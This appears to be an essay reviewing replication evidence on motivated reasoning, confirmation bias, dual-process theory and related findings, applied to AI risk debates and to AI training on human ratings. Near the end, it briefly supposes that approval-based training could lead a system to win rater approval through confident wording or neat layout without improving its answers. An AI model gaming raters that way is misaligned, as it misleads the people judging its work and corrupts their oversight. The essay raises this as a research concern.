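People show confirmation bias when they favour evidence for what they already believe, and motivated reasoning when they favour evidence for what they want to be true. The two often coincide, because people tend to like their own beliefs, but they can conflict. Someone who expects and dreads an AI catastrophe might believe bad news too readily because it fits the expectation, or good news too readily because it brings relief.

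*COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) cites a complication raised by Dan Kahan, who studies how political identity affects the way people treat facts. Loyalty to a group can shape both what people already believe and how they treat new information, so their beliefs may seem to cause the bias when loyalty causes both.

In the standard experiment, people on both sides of a political dispute read the same study or argument and rate its quality. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) pooled 51 such experiments on partisan bias, with more than 18,000 participants. On average, participants rated material higher when it favoured their own side, by r = 0.245, or about half a standard deviation. The effect was almost the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). Herd estimates that this is like giving favourable evidence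 a 4 instead of a 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Baron and Jost criticised the meta-analysis, and in a 2019 reply Ditto defended the pooled result but agreed that it did not settle whether the two sides are equally biased in general.

A gap in ratings can arise without any wish at all. Suppose that a company publishes a test in which its AI system came out as safe. Readers know that half of such tests are sound. A sound test gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one gives either answer at random. For a reader who already thought the system was 80% likely to be safe, the chance that a sound test would report safety is

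0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The chance that a flawed test would report this result is 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, this reader, who started out 80% confident that the system is safe, should now think the test is 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5), or about 60%, likely to be sound. A reader who started out 20% confident that the system is safe should think the test is only 34% likely to be sound. They disagree about the quality of the same test even though both reasoned correctly and neither has a stake in the result. Both should also become more confident that the system is safe, the first moving from 80% to 90% and the second from 20% to 37%.

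Druckman and McGrath (2019) concluded in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* that the data on climate change attitudes are equally consistent with people rejecting unwelcome facts and with everyone wanting the truth but trusting different sources. Andrew Little (2025) proved a more general result in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating*. If researchers know only something like a person's party, and not what that person believed beforehand, they can always describe an unmotivated reasoner with different starting beliefs who would have given the same answers.

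### Experiments that isolate the wish

Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, tried to get round this problem by asking some participants to judge the quality of a politically relevant study before they learned its result. These participants could not favour a result they liked, so their ratings provided an impartial benchmark for the ratings of people who already knew the result. In four experiments with 4,010 participants, people who knew the result gave biased ratings, and their preferences and prior beliefs each contributed separately to the bias. But the experimenters measured those preferences and beliefs instead of assigning them, so unmeasured beliefs could explain some of the apparent effect of preference.

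Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski avoided that weakness in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (2026) by assigning loyalties at random. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes how they gave people a fake personality test and put them in Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece". Because the teams were random, neither should have known more than the other about either country. Across two experiments with 1,411 people, participants more readily accepted statements that favoured their own team than statements that favoured the other. Herd describes the effects as small, but an invented bond with Spain is also a very weak motive. Some people may have answered to support their team without believing their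 answers.

In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler asked participants for an estimate that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. He then showed them a message that the truth was higher or lower than their estimate, and asked them to judge whether the message was true. A rational reader would have found both messages equally credible. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, report that people nevertheless tended to trust messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they preferred.

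Wanting a conclusion can also affect how hard people look for evidence against it. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards and choose which to turn over to test a rule, such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other". A card showing an even number would disprove the rule if it had a vowel on its back, but only about 25% of people chose that card in a meta-analysis of 228 experiments that Herd cites. Herd also describes a 2002 study by Erica Dawson and colleagues in which the rule implied that participants might die early. About 50% of the people who had this reason to want the rule to be false tested it properly, compared with about 15% of the others. That result needs a large preregistered replication.

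Little and Nunnari's own experiments rely on the principle that the order of evidence should not affect a rational person's final belief. They used real proposals from US ballots that had supporters and opponents in both parties. In the first experiment, participants saw which party's politicians tended to support a proposal, either before or after reading reasons for or against it. If party loyalty distorts how people read those reasons, an endorsement from their own party should influence them more when it comes first, but the order made no difference. Participants did rate reasons as more persuasive when they agreed with their earlier opinion or their party, which many older studies would have counted as motivated reasoning.

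In the second experiment, which did not involve political parties, the researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. Among participants who learned their side only after reading the information, stated willingness to vote for the proposal was about 7% higher in the group that had to defend it than in the group that had to oppose it. When participants knew their side before reading, the gap was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari tentatively conclude that having to argue matters more than partisanship or personal traits, and they speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters.

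### Does intelligence make it worse?

A popular claim is that clever people are more biased because they are better at defending what they want to believe. Kahan and colleagues published the best-known evidence for this in 2017 and called the effect motivated numeracy. They showed people invented data about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In one version, crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without a ban and fell in 21. Many people see that 223 is larger than 107 and conclude that bans increase crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without one, so the data support the ban.

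People who were good with numbers were better than others at solving the puzzle only when the right answer suited their politics. The most numerate participants were therefore the most divided along party lines.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test with 2,355 Americans, twice as many as in the original. Kahan had blamed earlier failed replications on unrepresentative samples, so they used a nationally representative panel and confirmed with one of the original researchers that it would meet this objection. They preregistered the study and added four topics: health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. Numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited the participant's politics. On gun control, the original topic, the bias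 was 19 percentage points among the less numerate half and a statistically insignificant 2 points among the more numerate half. Kahan had found the opposite pattern, though the difference between the halves here could be due to chance.

Across the five topics, participants were still 9.3 points more likely to be right when the correct answer agreed with their politics. After Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for people's earlier beliefs about the policy, this partisan gap was about 8 points, and the beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points.

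Most other attempts to replicate motivated numeracy have also gone badly:

- Stagnaro and colleagues count a 2021 preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues as having mixed results. They list six failures and one independent success, in Australia.
- Maguire and colleagues gave 1,500 Americans similar puzzles about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and a disputed COVID-19 drug. Republicans and Democrats hardly differed, whatever their numeracy, and seemed to rely on what they already believed about each question.
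- Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, say they reproduced the effect with 746 people, but they did not find that the more numerate were more polarised. They had planned a considerably larger sample.
- Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 people. Motivated numeracy appeared when they sorted people by their attitude to gun control, but not when they sorted them by political identity. They preregistered the study only after analysing data from 429 participants, and average accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

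Tappin, Pennycook and Rand used a different method in *Bayesian or biased?*, comparing people's final beliefs with what Bayes' rule required. More analytic thinkers came closer to the correct answer. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) is a philosophical critique of Kahan's explanation that would apply even if the effect had replicated. On Kahan's account, motivation affects whether people reason, but need not distort the reasoning itself. For example, someone may check the arithmetic only when a first glance suggests an unwelcome answer, but still do the arithmetic correctly.

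The verdict on motivated numeracy is "failed", but knowledge may have a different effect from numeracy. In a 2006 experiment by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, which Herd describes in detail, people with strong views and good political knowledge spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, mostly thinking of objections, even though the experimenters had told them to set their feelings aside. But a well-informed person will know more objections to a view they have already rejected, so this result is ambiguous in the same way as other studies that compare people who start with different beliefs.

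The verdict on confirmation bias in judging evidence is "held up but smaller". If about half of the answers in the Stagnaro study were right, its gap of 9.3 percentage points is roughly 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 in the meta-analysis. The comparison is loose because solving a puzzle is a different task from rating an argument. Motivated reasoning is "contested" because the experiments with random teams and blinded ratings support it, while those with COVID-19 puzzles and party endorsements showed no sign of it.

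### Avoiding the other side, and resisting it

People may also protect a belief by choosing what to read. Herd cites a 2009 meta-analysis by William Hart and colleagues, which found that participants favoured material that agreed with them, with an average odds ratio of 1.92. At that ratio, someone choosing between an article that agrees with them and one that disagrees would pick the first about 66% of the time. The equivalent d is about 0.36. Lewis and colleagues' comparison of meta-analyses with multi-lab replications suggests that a multi-lab test might find an effect well under half that size, but nobody seems to have run one, so the strict verdict is "not tested". Some of the preference may be sensible, because it is reasonable to read sources you think are reliable.

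A more pessimistic idea is the backfire effect, in which contrary evidence strengthens people's beliefs. If it were common, publishing evidence of AI risk could harden the views of sceptics, and reassuring test results could harden those of people who are worried. The best-known demonstration concerned corrections to the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. In 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reported testing corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. According to Herd, the effect was specific to the Iraqi weapons claim, did not appear even in fairly similar cases, and has "failed" as a general tendency.

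Attempts to persuade people may still backfire occasionally. Druckman and McGrath's 2018 draft describes an experiment in which Republicans each read one of eight messages in favour of government action on climate change. None of the messages increased support, and three reduced it. This need not be irrational, because someone who thinks a speaker is well informed but has opposing interests may sensibly do the opposite of what the speaker recommends. In *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, Kim found that partisans accepted both welcome and unwelcome information when nothing in the experiment provoked hostile feelings. Evidence about AI may therefore persuade people more easily when it comes without an attack on them.

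### Cognitive dissonance

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance might explain why people come to believe what suits them. According to the theory, people find conflict between their beliefs and actions unpleasant, and often relieve it by changing the belief. An engineer who fears AI but helps to build it might decide that it is safe. A campaigner whose predicted date for disaster has passed might become more committed. Both examples resemble famous studies whose findings recent research has challenged.

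The engineer's case resembles the induced-compliance experiment, in which people write an essay against their own opinion. Some feel they chose freely to write it, and others feel they had no choice. Dissonance theory predicts that those who chose freely will move further towards the essay's position, because they can't blame anyone else for what they wrote. David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories, and having a choice made no significant difference. People who wrote against their own view did move towards the essay's position, compared with people who wrote about something neutral, but thinking of arguments for it could have persuaded them without any discomfort about contradicting themselves. The verdict on the predicted effect of choice is "failed", though dissonance theory also rests on other kinds of experiment.

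Writers who compare people worried about AI to a doomsday cult that grows stronger with each failed prediction usually rely on *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They followed a small group whose leader, Dorothy Martin, had predicted a great flood for December 1954. In their account, the believers began to seek converts eagerly after the flood failed to arrive. Thomas Kelly (2025) examined newly opened archives and concluded that this was false. He found that the group had been seeking converts well before the date, and that it soon broke up and largely gave up its beliefs. He also found that the researchers had interfered, with Riecken posing as a spiritual authority. The case therefore no longer supports the comparison. Some groups may still behave that way, but the evidence would have to come from other cases.

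### Do small biases compound?

The effects that replicated are modest, but Herd argues in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* that they compound. Someone who thinks about AI for months frames the question, then selects, evaluates and remembers evidence, and a bias at one stage affects what reaches the next. Trusted friends and experts add their own biases at every stage.

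Herd expresses each bias as a Bayes factor, the number by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a claim is true. A factor of 2 turns even odds (50%) into odds of 2 to 1 (67%). The table shows the factors for a "typical thinker", which Herd bases on the average study participant.

| Stage | Own bias | Bias from trusted people | Basis for the figure on own bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | 1.25 | 1.25 | A guess |
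| Selecting evidence | 1.9 | 2 | Hart's meta-analysis |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 | Ratings often 8% to 16% higher for congenial evidence |
| Remembering evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 | Recall up to about 10% better for congenial evidence, but sometimes no better or worse |

The figures for trusted people come mainly from an assumption that their influence is about as large as one's own bias. Multiplying all eight numbers gives 9.01. Because the biases won't always push in the same direction, Herd keeps only 70% of the part above 1:

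1 + 0.7 × (9.01 − 1) ≈ 6.6.

On this model, a typical thinker whose evidence justified 50% confidence would instead hold odds of 6.6 to 1, or about 87% confidence. Herd's figure is 58% for someone who works very hard to avoid bias and 97% for someone in an echo chamber who makes no effort to avoid it.

Most of the distance from 50% to 87% depends on guesses. If we use only a person's own biases at the three stages with measured effects, and assume that all three push the same way, the result is

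1.9 × 1.12 × 1.1 ≈ 2.34,

or 70%. Even those measurements may be too high. Cutting the part of each factor above 1 by 60%, the fall in the median effect size in SCORE, gives

1.36 × 1.048 × 1.04 ≈ 1.48,

or about 60%. A person who makes a point of reading both sides equally would remove the largest factor. The other two, at their original size, would then raise 50% to only about 55%.

None of these answers is reliable, because the model treats ratings and reading habits as if they were Bayes factors. Rating an argument at 4 instead of 3.5 doesn't show how far it moved the reader's belief. It is also unclear how often to apply the factor. Herd uses 1.12 once for all the evidence, but if a reader overvalued each of ten congenial arguments by that amount, the combined factor would be 1.12¹⁰, or about 3.1.

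Selective reading raises a similar problem. Suppose someone reads 19 articles in favour of a claim and 10 against it, close to the ratio in Hart's meta-analysis, and each article should multiply the odds by 1.05 in its own direction. The nine extra articles then multiply the odds by 1.05⁹, or about 1.6. If each article is worth a factor of 1.2 instead, they multiply the odds by about 5.2. If the extra articles only repeat the others, they should not change the odds at all. The same reading habit can therefore do almost no harm or a great deal, depending on how much new evidence each article adds, which the ratio of 1.9 doesn't measure.

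The stages may also overlap. Someone who remembers arguments for their own side better will have more of them in mind when evaluating the next one, so an experiment that measures bias in evaluation may already capture part of the memory bias. As a rough check, Herd points to large gaps in the beliefs of US voters, such as a 57-point gap between Republicans and Democrats on whether the 2020 election was stolen. But two groups that trust different news sources could differ by that much without any motivated reasoning.

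Measuring the final belief would avoid the multiplication. Little and Nunnari's experiment on arguing did this on a small scale. Knowing their side in advance could affect how participants noticed, judged and remembered the information, and the combined effect widened the gap in voting intentions by about 5 points. Participants read only four pieces of information and couldn't choose them, so months of selective reading might have a larger effect.

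Herd calls the numbers little better than order-of-magnitude estimates and invites readers to substitute their own. The figure of 1.9 may not apply to experts, who usually know the main arguments on every side, so for them selection may mean deciding which ones to take seriously. The model also omits a process that could make the total larger. If one expert adopts a colleague's view and a third person counts both as independent opinions, a community can become confident without any new evidence. Herd firmly claims only that biases compound in complex reasoning, which is plausible, but nobody has measured by how much.

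### Developers and the people who warn about AI

No published experiment seems to have tested motivated reasoning in AI developers or AI risk campaigners. Their opinions often match their jobs, but that is weak evidence of bias, because people are more likely to choose jobs that fit what they already believe. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, for example, is more likely to join a group that opposes it than a company that builds it. Opinions would therefore match jobs even if no job ever changed anyone's mind. Researchers could get stronger evidence by recording people's estimates of the risk before they apply to AI companies, then comparing how opinions change among those who narrowly got a job and those who narrowly missed one.

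The experiments on arguing suggest that the people most prone to this distortion are those who must defend a position, such as company spokespeople, campaigners and researchers with a well-known public view, on either side of the debate. Studies have overturned the best evidence that intelligence makes the problem worse, but they used puzzles with a right answer, which ability helps people find. No one can yet check whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so these studies give clever people little reason to think they are protected.

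When equally informed people disagree, at least some of them must be wrong, so Herd's advice to be less certain in such cases doesn't depend on any of these experiments. One reader replied that people need to match their confidence to their accuracy, not lower it in every case. Two others said they had learned from tests or forecasting practice that they were underconfident.

Blinding is a more specific remedy. Reviewers could judge the design of a safety test before they learn whether the AI system passed, as participants did in Celniker and Ditto's experiments. The title of Celniker's 2022 dissertation, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, states the expected benefit. Both AI companies and their critics could blind their own reviewers. This would work even if the bias came entirely from prior beliefs, because a reviewer who doesn't know the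 result can't mark the test down because of it.

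## Is slow, deliberate thinking a better guide than quick intuition?

A familiar remedy for bad judgement is to think for longer, and dual-process theory seems to explain why that should help. Irving and Askell rely on the theory in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* when they suggest that AI systems should learn from people's slow Type 2 thinking as well as their fast Type 1 answers. Whether developers should pay for slower answers depends on how much deliberation improves them.

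### What the theory claims

*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defends a default-interventionist version of dual-process theory. Type 1 (intuitive) processes produce a default answer, which Type 2 (deliberate) processes may then check or replace. Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* describes the same sequence. In Steven Sloman's rival version, both types run at the same time and compete.

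Evans and Stanovich define a Type 1 process as one that is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever something triggers it, and that doesn't need working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold and manipulate at once. A Type 2 process does need working memory, and it lets people think through hypothetical situations without confusing them with their beliefs about the real world. Speed, effort and awareness often go with one type or the other, but they aren't part of the definition. Evans and Stanovich no longer use the labels "System 1" and "System 2", which wrongly suggest that the brain has exactly two systems, because Type 1 alone covers many separate processes, including habits and practised skills.

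The standard illustration is a puzzle. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat is $1.00 more expensive than the ball, what is the price of the ball? Most people think of 10 cents first. But if the ball costs b dollars, then

b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10,

so 2b = 0.10, and the ball costs 5 cents. A 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. On the default-interventionist account, "10 cents" is the Type 1 default, and people get the puzzle right when Type 2 thinking catches the mistake.

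The puzzle is one of three in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. In another, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. It covers half the lake after 47 days, but many people say 24.

### Errors that survive a second look

Errors on the bat-and-ball puzzle are easy to reproduce. In *Upon Repeated Reflection*, 53.2% of online participants said the ball cost 10 cents, 43.5% gave the correct answer of 5 cents, and 3.3% gave another answer. Frederick and Andrew Meyer later ran 59 studies, mainly on this puzzle, with more than 70,000 participants. According to Nick Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, nearly half of the online participants stuck to 10 cents even after the researchers told them it was wrong. Those people had a strong reason to think again, so a failure to reflect can't fully explain their errors.

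Response times also give the theory only partial support. *Slower is not always better* reports that people who solved the bat-and-ball problem took longer than those who said 10 cents, as the theory predicts, but the other two puzzles in the test showed no such difference.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. In 1983, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be a cigarette. Evans and Stanovich give the share of participants who accepted each kind of argument, combined over three experiments.

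| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 89% | 56% |
| Conclusion does not follow | 71% | 10% |

Both logic and belief affected people's answers, and the effect of belief was stronger when the argument was invalid. Belief bias does not seem to have had a large preregistered replication, but detecting a gap of 61 percentage points doesn't require a large sample, and researchers have found the effect many times since 1983. It is fairest to say that both belief bias and errors on reflection puzzles have held up.

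### Where correct answers come from

If deliberation corrects intuition, people who solve the bat-and-ball problem should usually start with the wrong answer. Researchers can check this by asking for two answers. *Adieu Bias* describes a typical procedure. Participants memorise a pattern of four dots in a grid, which occupies their working memory, and then have three seconds to answer a problem. They then pick out the pattern they saw and answer the problem again with no time limit.

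Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, ran seven studies with the bat-and-ball problem. Most people who ended up with the right answer had already given it under pressure. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, reviews similar results for other reasoning problems.

Deliberation can still be useful despite this result. Suppose 20 people in a hundred answer correctly at first and 30 do after reflection, including the original 20. Two-thirds of the correct final answers were then intuitive, but reflection still raised the number of correct answers by half. It also failed to help 70 of the 80 people who started out wrong. In a large study covering many classic problems, Asher Lawson, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found that restricting deliberation lowered accuracy from 62% to 52%, so deliberation helped, but people evidently solved many of the problems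 without much of it.

Some people may have practised arithmetic and probability so much that the right answer comes to them automatically. Thompson and colleagues (2018) found that statistical information interfered with stereotype-based judgements in people with high cognitive ability, which would happen if the statistics came to mind unprompted. Part of these people's advantage may therefore be better intuition.

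Even people who answer wrongly may sense a problem. De Neys describes a game in which drawing a red marble wins a prize. Players choose between a small tray with one red marble among 10 and a large tray with nine among 100. Many choose the large tray because it has more red marbles, although it gives a 9% chance of winning instead of 10%. In a version without this conflict, the large tray has 11 red marbles, so choosing it is correct. In problems like these, people who make the error tend to take longer and feel less confident than people answering the version without a conflict, though a few studies have not found this.

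Meyer and Frederick doubt that most correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem are intuitive. Byrd asked people to think aloud while solving such puzzles and found that about 20% to 80% of correct answers came without reflection, depending on the puzzle, with the higher rates for the bat and ball. Participants in timed experiments might also deliberate briefly within the time limit, and De Neys concedes that no experiment can fully exclude this, because the theory doesn't specify how many seconds of thought count as deliberation. The claim that correct answers come mainly from deliberation correcting intuition is "contested".

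### Are the two types real?

In 2018, David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued that the division of thinking into two types is a myth. Mental processes vary in speed, effort, awareness and intention, and these features often don't go together. For example, a skilled typist's keystrokes are fast and need little attention, but are intentional. Melnikoff and Bargh saw no evidence that the features were correlated strongly enough to justify two types.

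Evans and Stanovich had already answered a similar criticism by Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer, who pointed out that six either-or features allow 64 combinations. If all six features always went together, only two combinations would occur. Evans and Stanovich replied that no theory in psychology could meet such a standard, and that only the defining features have to go together.

The evidence for two distinct types of thinking includes experiments on belief bias. When people have to answer quickly or remember something else at the same time, they become less logical and rely more on belief. If these conditions only made the task harder, people should guess more, and both logic and belief should have less influence on their answers. The results are good evidence that working memory helps people set their beliefs aside. They are weaker evidence for two distinct types of thinking, because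 a single process that used more information over time might produce the same pattern.

De Neys takes no side on whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or in degree, but raises a problem for both views. If only deliberation can produce the correct answer, it is unclear how a person knows when to deliberate. To notice that "10 cents" conflicts with the answer deliberation would give, they would already need to have worked that answer out. The problem disappears if intuition can suggest several answers and people deliberate when none is clearly strongest.

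### Willpower, fonts and generosity

Deliberate (Type 2) thinking takes effort, and according to the theory of ego depletion, effort draws on a limited supply of willpower. In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues had hungry students eat radishes while resisting freshly baked cookies. These students gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with 19 for students who could eat the cookies. If the theory were right, people who rate AI outputs would run short of self-control during the day and fall back on their first impressions.

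The first multi-lab test, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, tested 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories and found an effect size of d = 0.04. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that the experiment did not properly test their theory. Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory* quotes their explanation that they had approved the method under time pressure because there were "no other viable options". They promised to run their own project with procedures they trusted.

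Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) kept that promise in *A multi-site preregistered paradigmatic test of the ego-depletion effect*. With 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories, they found an effect of d = 0.06, which was not significant. The data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if the effect was around 0.30. Including people the preregistered plan excluded raised the estimate to 0.08, which was significant. At that size, a random person from the depleted group would do worse than a random person from the other group about 52% of the time. The verdict is "failed", although the effect seemed larger among people who reported more fatigue.

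These laboratory tasks lasted minutes, so they can't show whether raters get worse over an eight-hour shift. Developers could find out by mixing questions with known answers into the raters' work throughout the day.

A second finding suggested that simply making text harder to read prompts Type 2 thinking. In 2007, Adam Alter and colleagues gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to 40 Princeton students. Of those who read it in a clear font, 90% made at least one mistake, compared with 35% of those who read it in a faint, hard-to-read font. In 2015, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect on accuracy, so the verdict is "failed".

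The third finding comes from David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, who reported in 2012 that people gave more money to a shared project when they had to decide within 10 seconds than when they had to wait at least that long. They concluded that people are cooperative by instinct and become selfish on reflection.

Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories. When they analysed only the people who had obeyed the time limits, as the original study did, the hurried group gave 10.37 percentage points more than the group told to wait, compared with 15.31 in the original. But about 66% of the hurried group had missed the deadline, while 7.5% of the other group had answered too soon. Excluding these people meant comparing unusually quick deciders with almost everyone in the other group, and quick deciders may be more generous however long they have. When they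 included everybody, the hurried group gave 0.37 percentage points less.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Rand found that conditions favouring intuition raised cooperation by 3.1% on average. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues pooled 82 experiments and found a small positive effect, but it disappeared when they excluded six experiments that told people to rely on emotion. The verdict on the claim that time pressure increases cooperation is "failed".

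### Does reflection improve moral judgements?

Researchers can tell whether reflection helped with the bat-and-ball problem because it has a correct answer, but many questions that developers ask about values have no agreed answer. Greene's dual-process theory of morality concerns one such disagreement. Most people would divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but most would not push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although either act sacrifices one person to save five. Greene attributes the difference to an automatic emotional reaction against pushing. On this account, people need Type 2 thinking to override the reaction and reach the utilitarian answer, which is based only on consequences.

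In 2022, Bence Bago and colleagues replicated the finding that people judge killing less acceptable when it involves physical force. Their study included 27,502 people in 45 countries, and the effect appeared in every region.

Greene's explanation of how people reach their answers has weaker support:

- In a 2008 experiment by Greene and colleagues, an extra mental task slowed utilitarian judgements but didn't make them less common.
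- In 2009, Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed response times that had supported the theory, and found that a few unusual dilemmas had produced the pattern.
- In 2016, Gustav Tinghög and colleagues tested more than 1,400 people in three countries. Neither time pressure nor an extra mental task changed their answers to trolley dilemmas.
- De Neys reports that in two-response experiments, people who finally gave the utilitarian answer had usually given it at once.

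The verdict on the claim that utilitarian judgements depend on deliberation is "contested".

Even if the claim were true, the deliberate answer wouldn't necessarily be better. Greene argues that moral intuitions work well for familiar problems but are unreliable for new ones. This resembles Kahneman and Klein's view that intuition needs practice with clear feedback, but nobody gets feedback on whether it was right to push the man. A person who believes in absolute rights could reply that people had reasoned themselves out of a sound conviction.

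Reflection can also change preferences for the worse. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate five jams. The ratings correlated with expert rankings at 0.55 among students who only tasted the jams, but at 0.11 among those who first had to analyse their reasons for liking each one. The study had only 49 participants. It does not seem to have had a large preregistered replication, so the finding is "not tested".

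On disputed issues, reflection may mainly make people more consistent. In *Reasoning about climate change*, participants rated their agreement with arguments about global warming, first by instinct and then after thinking. More thinking brought their ratings closer to what they already believed. It did not add partisan bias, and Stagnaro and colleagues likewise did not find more partisan bias among numerate people. Greater consistency is an improvement if a person's existing beliefs are sound, but if they are mistaken, it leads the person to misjudge new arguments too.

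### Do people know their own reasons?

Developers may also want to know why people prefer one answer to another. In a 2018 talk, Askell argued that knowing these reasons would let an AI system learn faster. A system that knows roughly how much people like to eat at a meal doesn't have to ask whether they would prefer an omelette or 1,000 hot dogs. But if people invent their reasons after choosing, a system that learns from those reasons could draw the wrong conclusions.

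In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case against trusting people's reports of why they made a choice. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. 12% chose the pair on the far left, and 40% chose the one on the far right. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that the shoppers may have been right about their reasons. If people looked at the stockings from left to right and compared each pair with the previous one, position would affect their choice only through those comparisons. A shopper who said the chosen pair seemed better made could have been describing the comparison accurately.

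Choice blindness experiments are harder to explain in this way. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. People noticed the swap immediately on only 13% of these trials, and on no more than 26% when later reports of noticing were included. Some people who didn't notice praised features that only the rejected face had.

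Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg then used a trick questionnaire that reversed people's answers about moral principles and current issues. Of 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said. In a later study of political opinions, making such arguments shifted participants' views, and the shift was still detectable a week later.

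None of these experiments seems to have had a large preregistered multi-lab replication, so choice blindness is strictly "not tested", although its discoverers have found it in many settings. Other work suggests that the blindness is not inevitable. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues found that people noticed 80% of swapped photographs after an interviewer had helped them recall how they chose, compared with 33% without such help. Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) found that people's reports of how much weight they had given to different features of their options often matched the weights that best explained their choices. The general claim that people can't report their real reasons is "contested".

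A person's reason for a choice is useful to an AI developer if it predicts what the person will choose next, even if the developer doesn't know whether it caused the first choice. The developer can test the prediction with further questions.

### Should AI learn from considered judgements?

Raters' first impressions are a problem because raters often share them. Suppose that raters must choose between 5 and 10 cents for the price of the ball, in the proportions from *Upon Repeated Reflection*. The majority would choose 10 cents, the wrong answer, about 85% of the time with 101 raters and about 99.9% of the time with 1,001. Collecting more answers therefore makes the majority more likely to be wrong. This argument depends only on the error rates, not on how many types of thinking there are.

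AI training could also make first impressions less reliable. According to Evans and Stanovich, intuition works well in a "benign" environment, where cues are familiar and useful, but badly in a "hostile" one, where other people arrange the cues for their own advantage, as advertisers and supermarket designers do. Training that rewards whatever raters approve of could create a hostile environment without anyone intending it, because a system might learn to win approval with confident wording or a neat layout. This concern applies even without dual-process theory, as long as quick judgements depend on cues that a system can produce without improving its answers.

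Giving raters more time would help with some questions, but others hardly need any thought, such as Askell's example of whether an assistant should save someone 20 minutes or 10. Lawson and colleagues found a 10-point difference in accuracy, which suggests a modest benefit for harder questions. Extra time may not be enough, though, since some people stuck to 10 cents even after a correction. Irving and Askell suggest asking which option people prefer "in light of" a particular argument, which gives them new information as well as a reason to reconsider. Raters could also state their confidence, because people seem to be less sure of an answer when they sense a conflict.

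A more ambitious proposal is to align AI with the judgements people would make under ideal conditions. Irving and Askell describe someone who has all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in avoiding biases. They call the resulting answers "reflective equilibrium", a term from philosophy. Yudkowsky made a similar proposal in 2004, called "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI system would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to who they wished to be.

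These proposals don't depend on ego depletion or on there being two types of thinking, but they do assume that reflection leads to a definite conclusion. A person might reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they hear the arguments. Choice blindness makes this a serious possibility, since people can come to hold a view because they have just defended it. Irving and Askell acknowledge that reflective equilibrium may not be well defined for real people. They quote the economist Robert Sugden's objection that a human being is not a perfectly rational agent trapped inside "an error-prone psychological shell".

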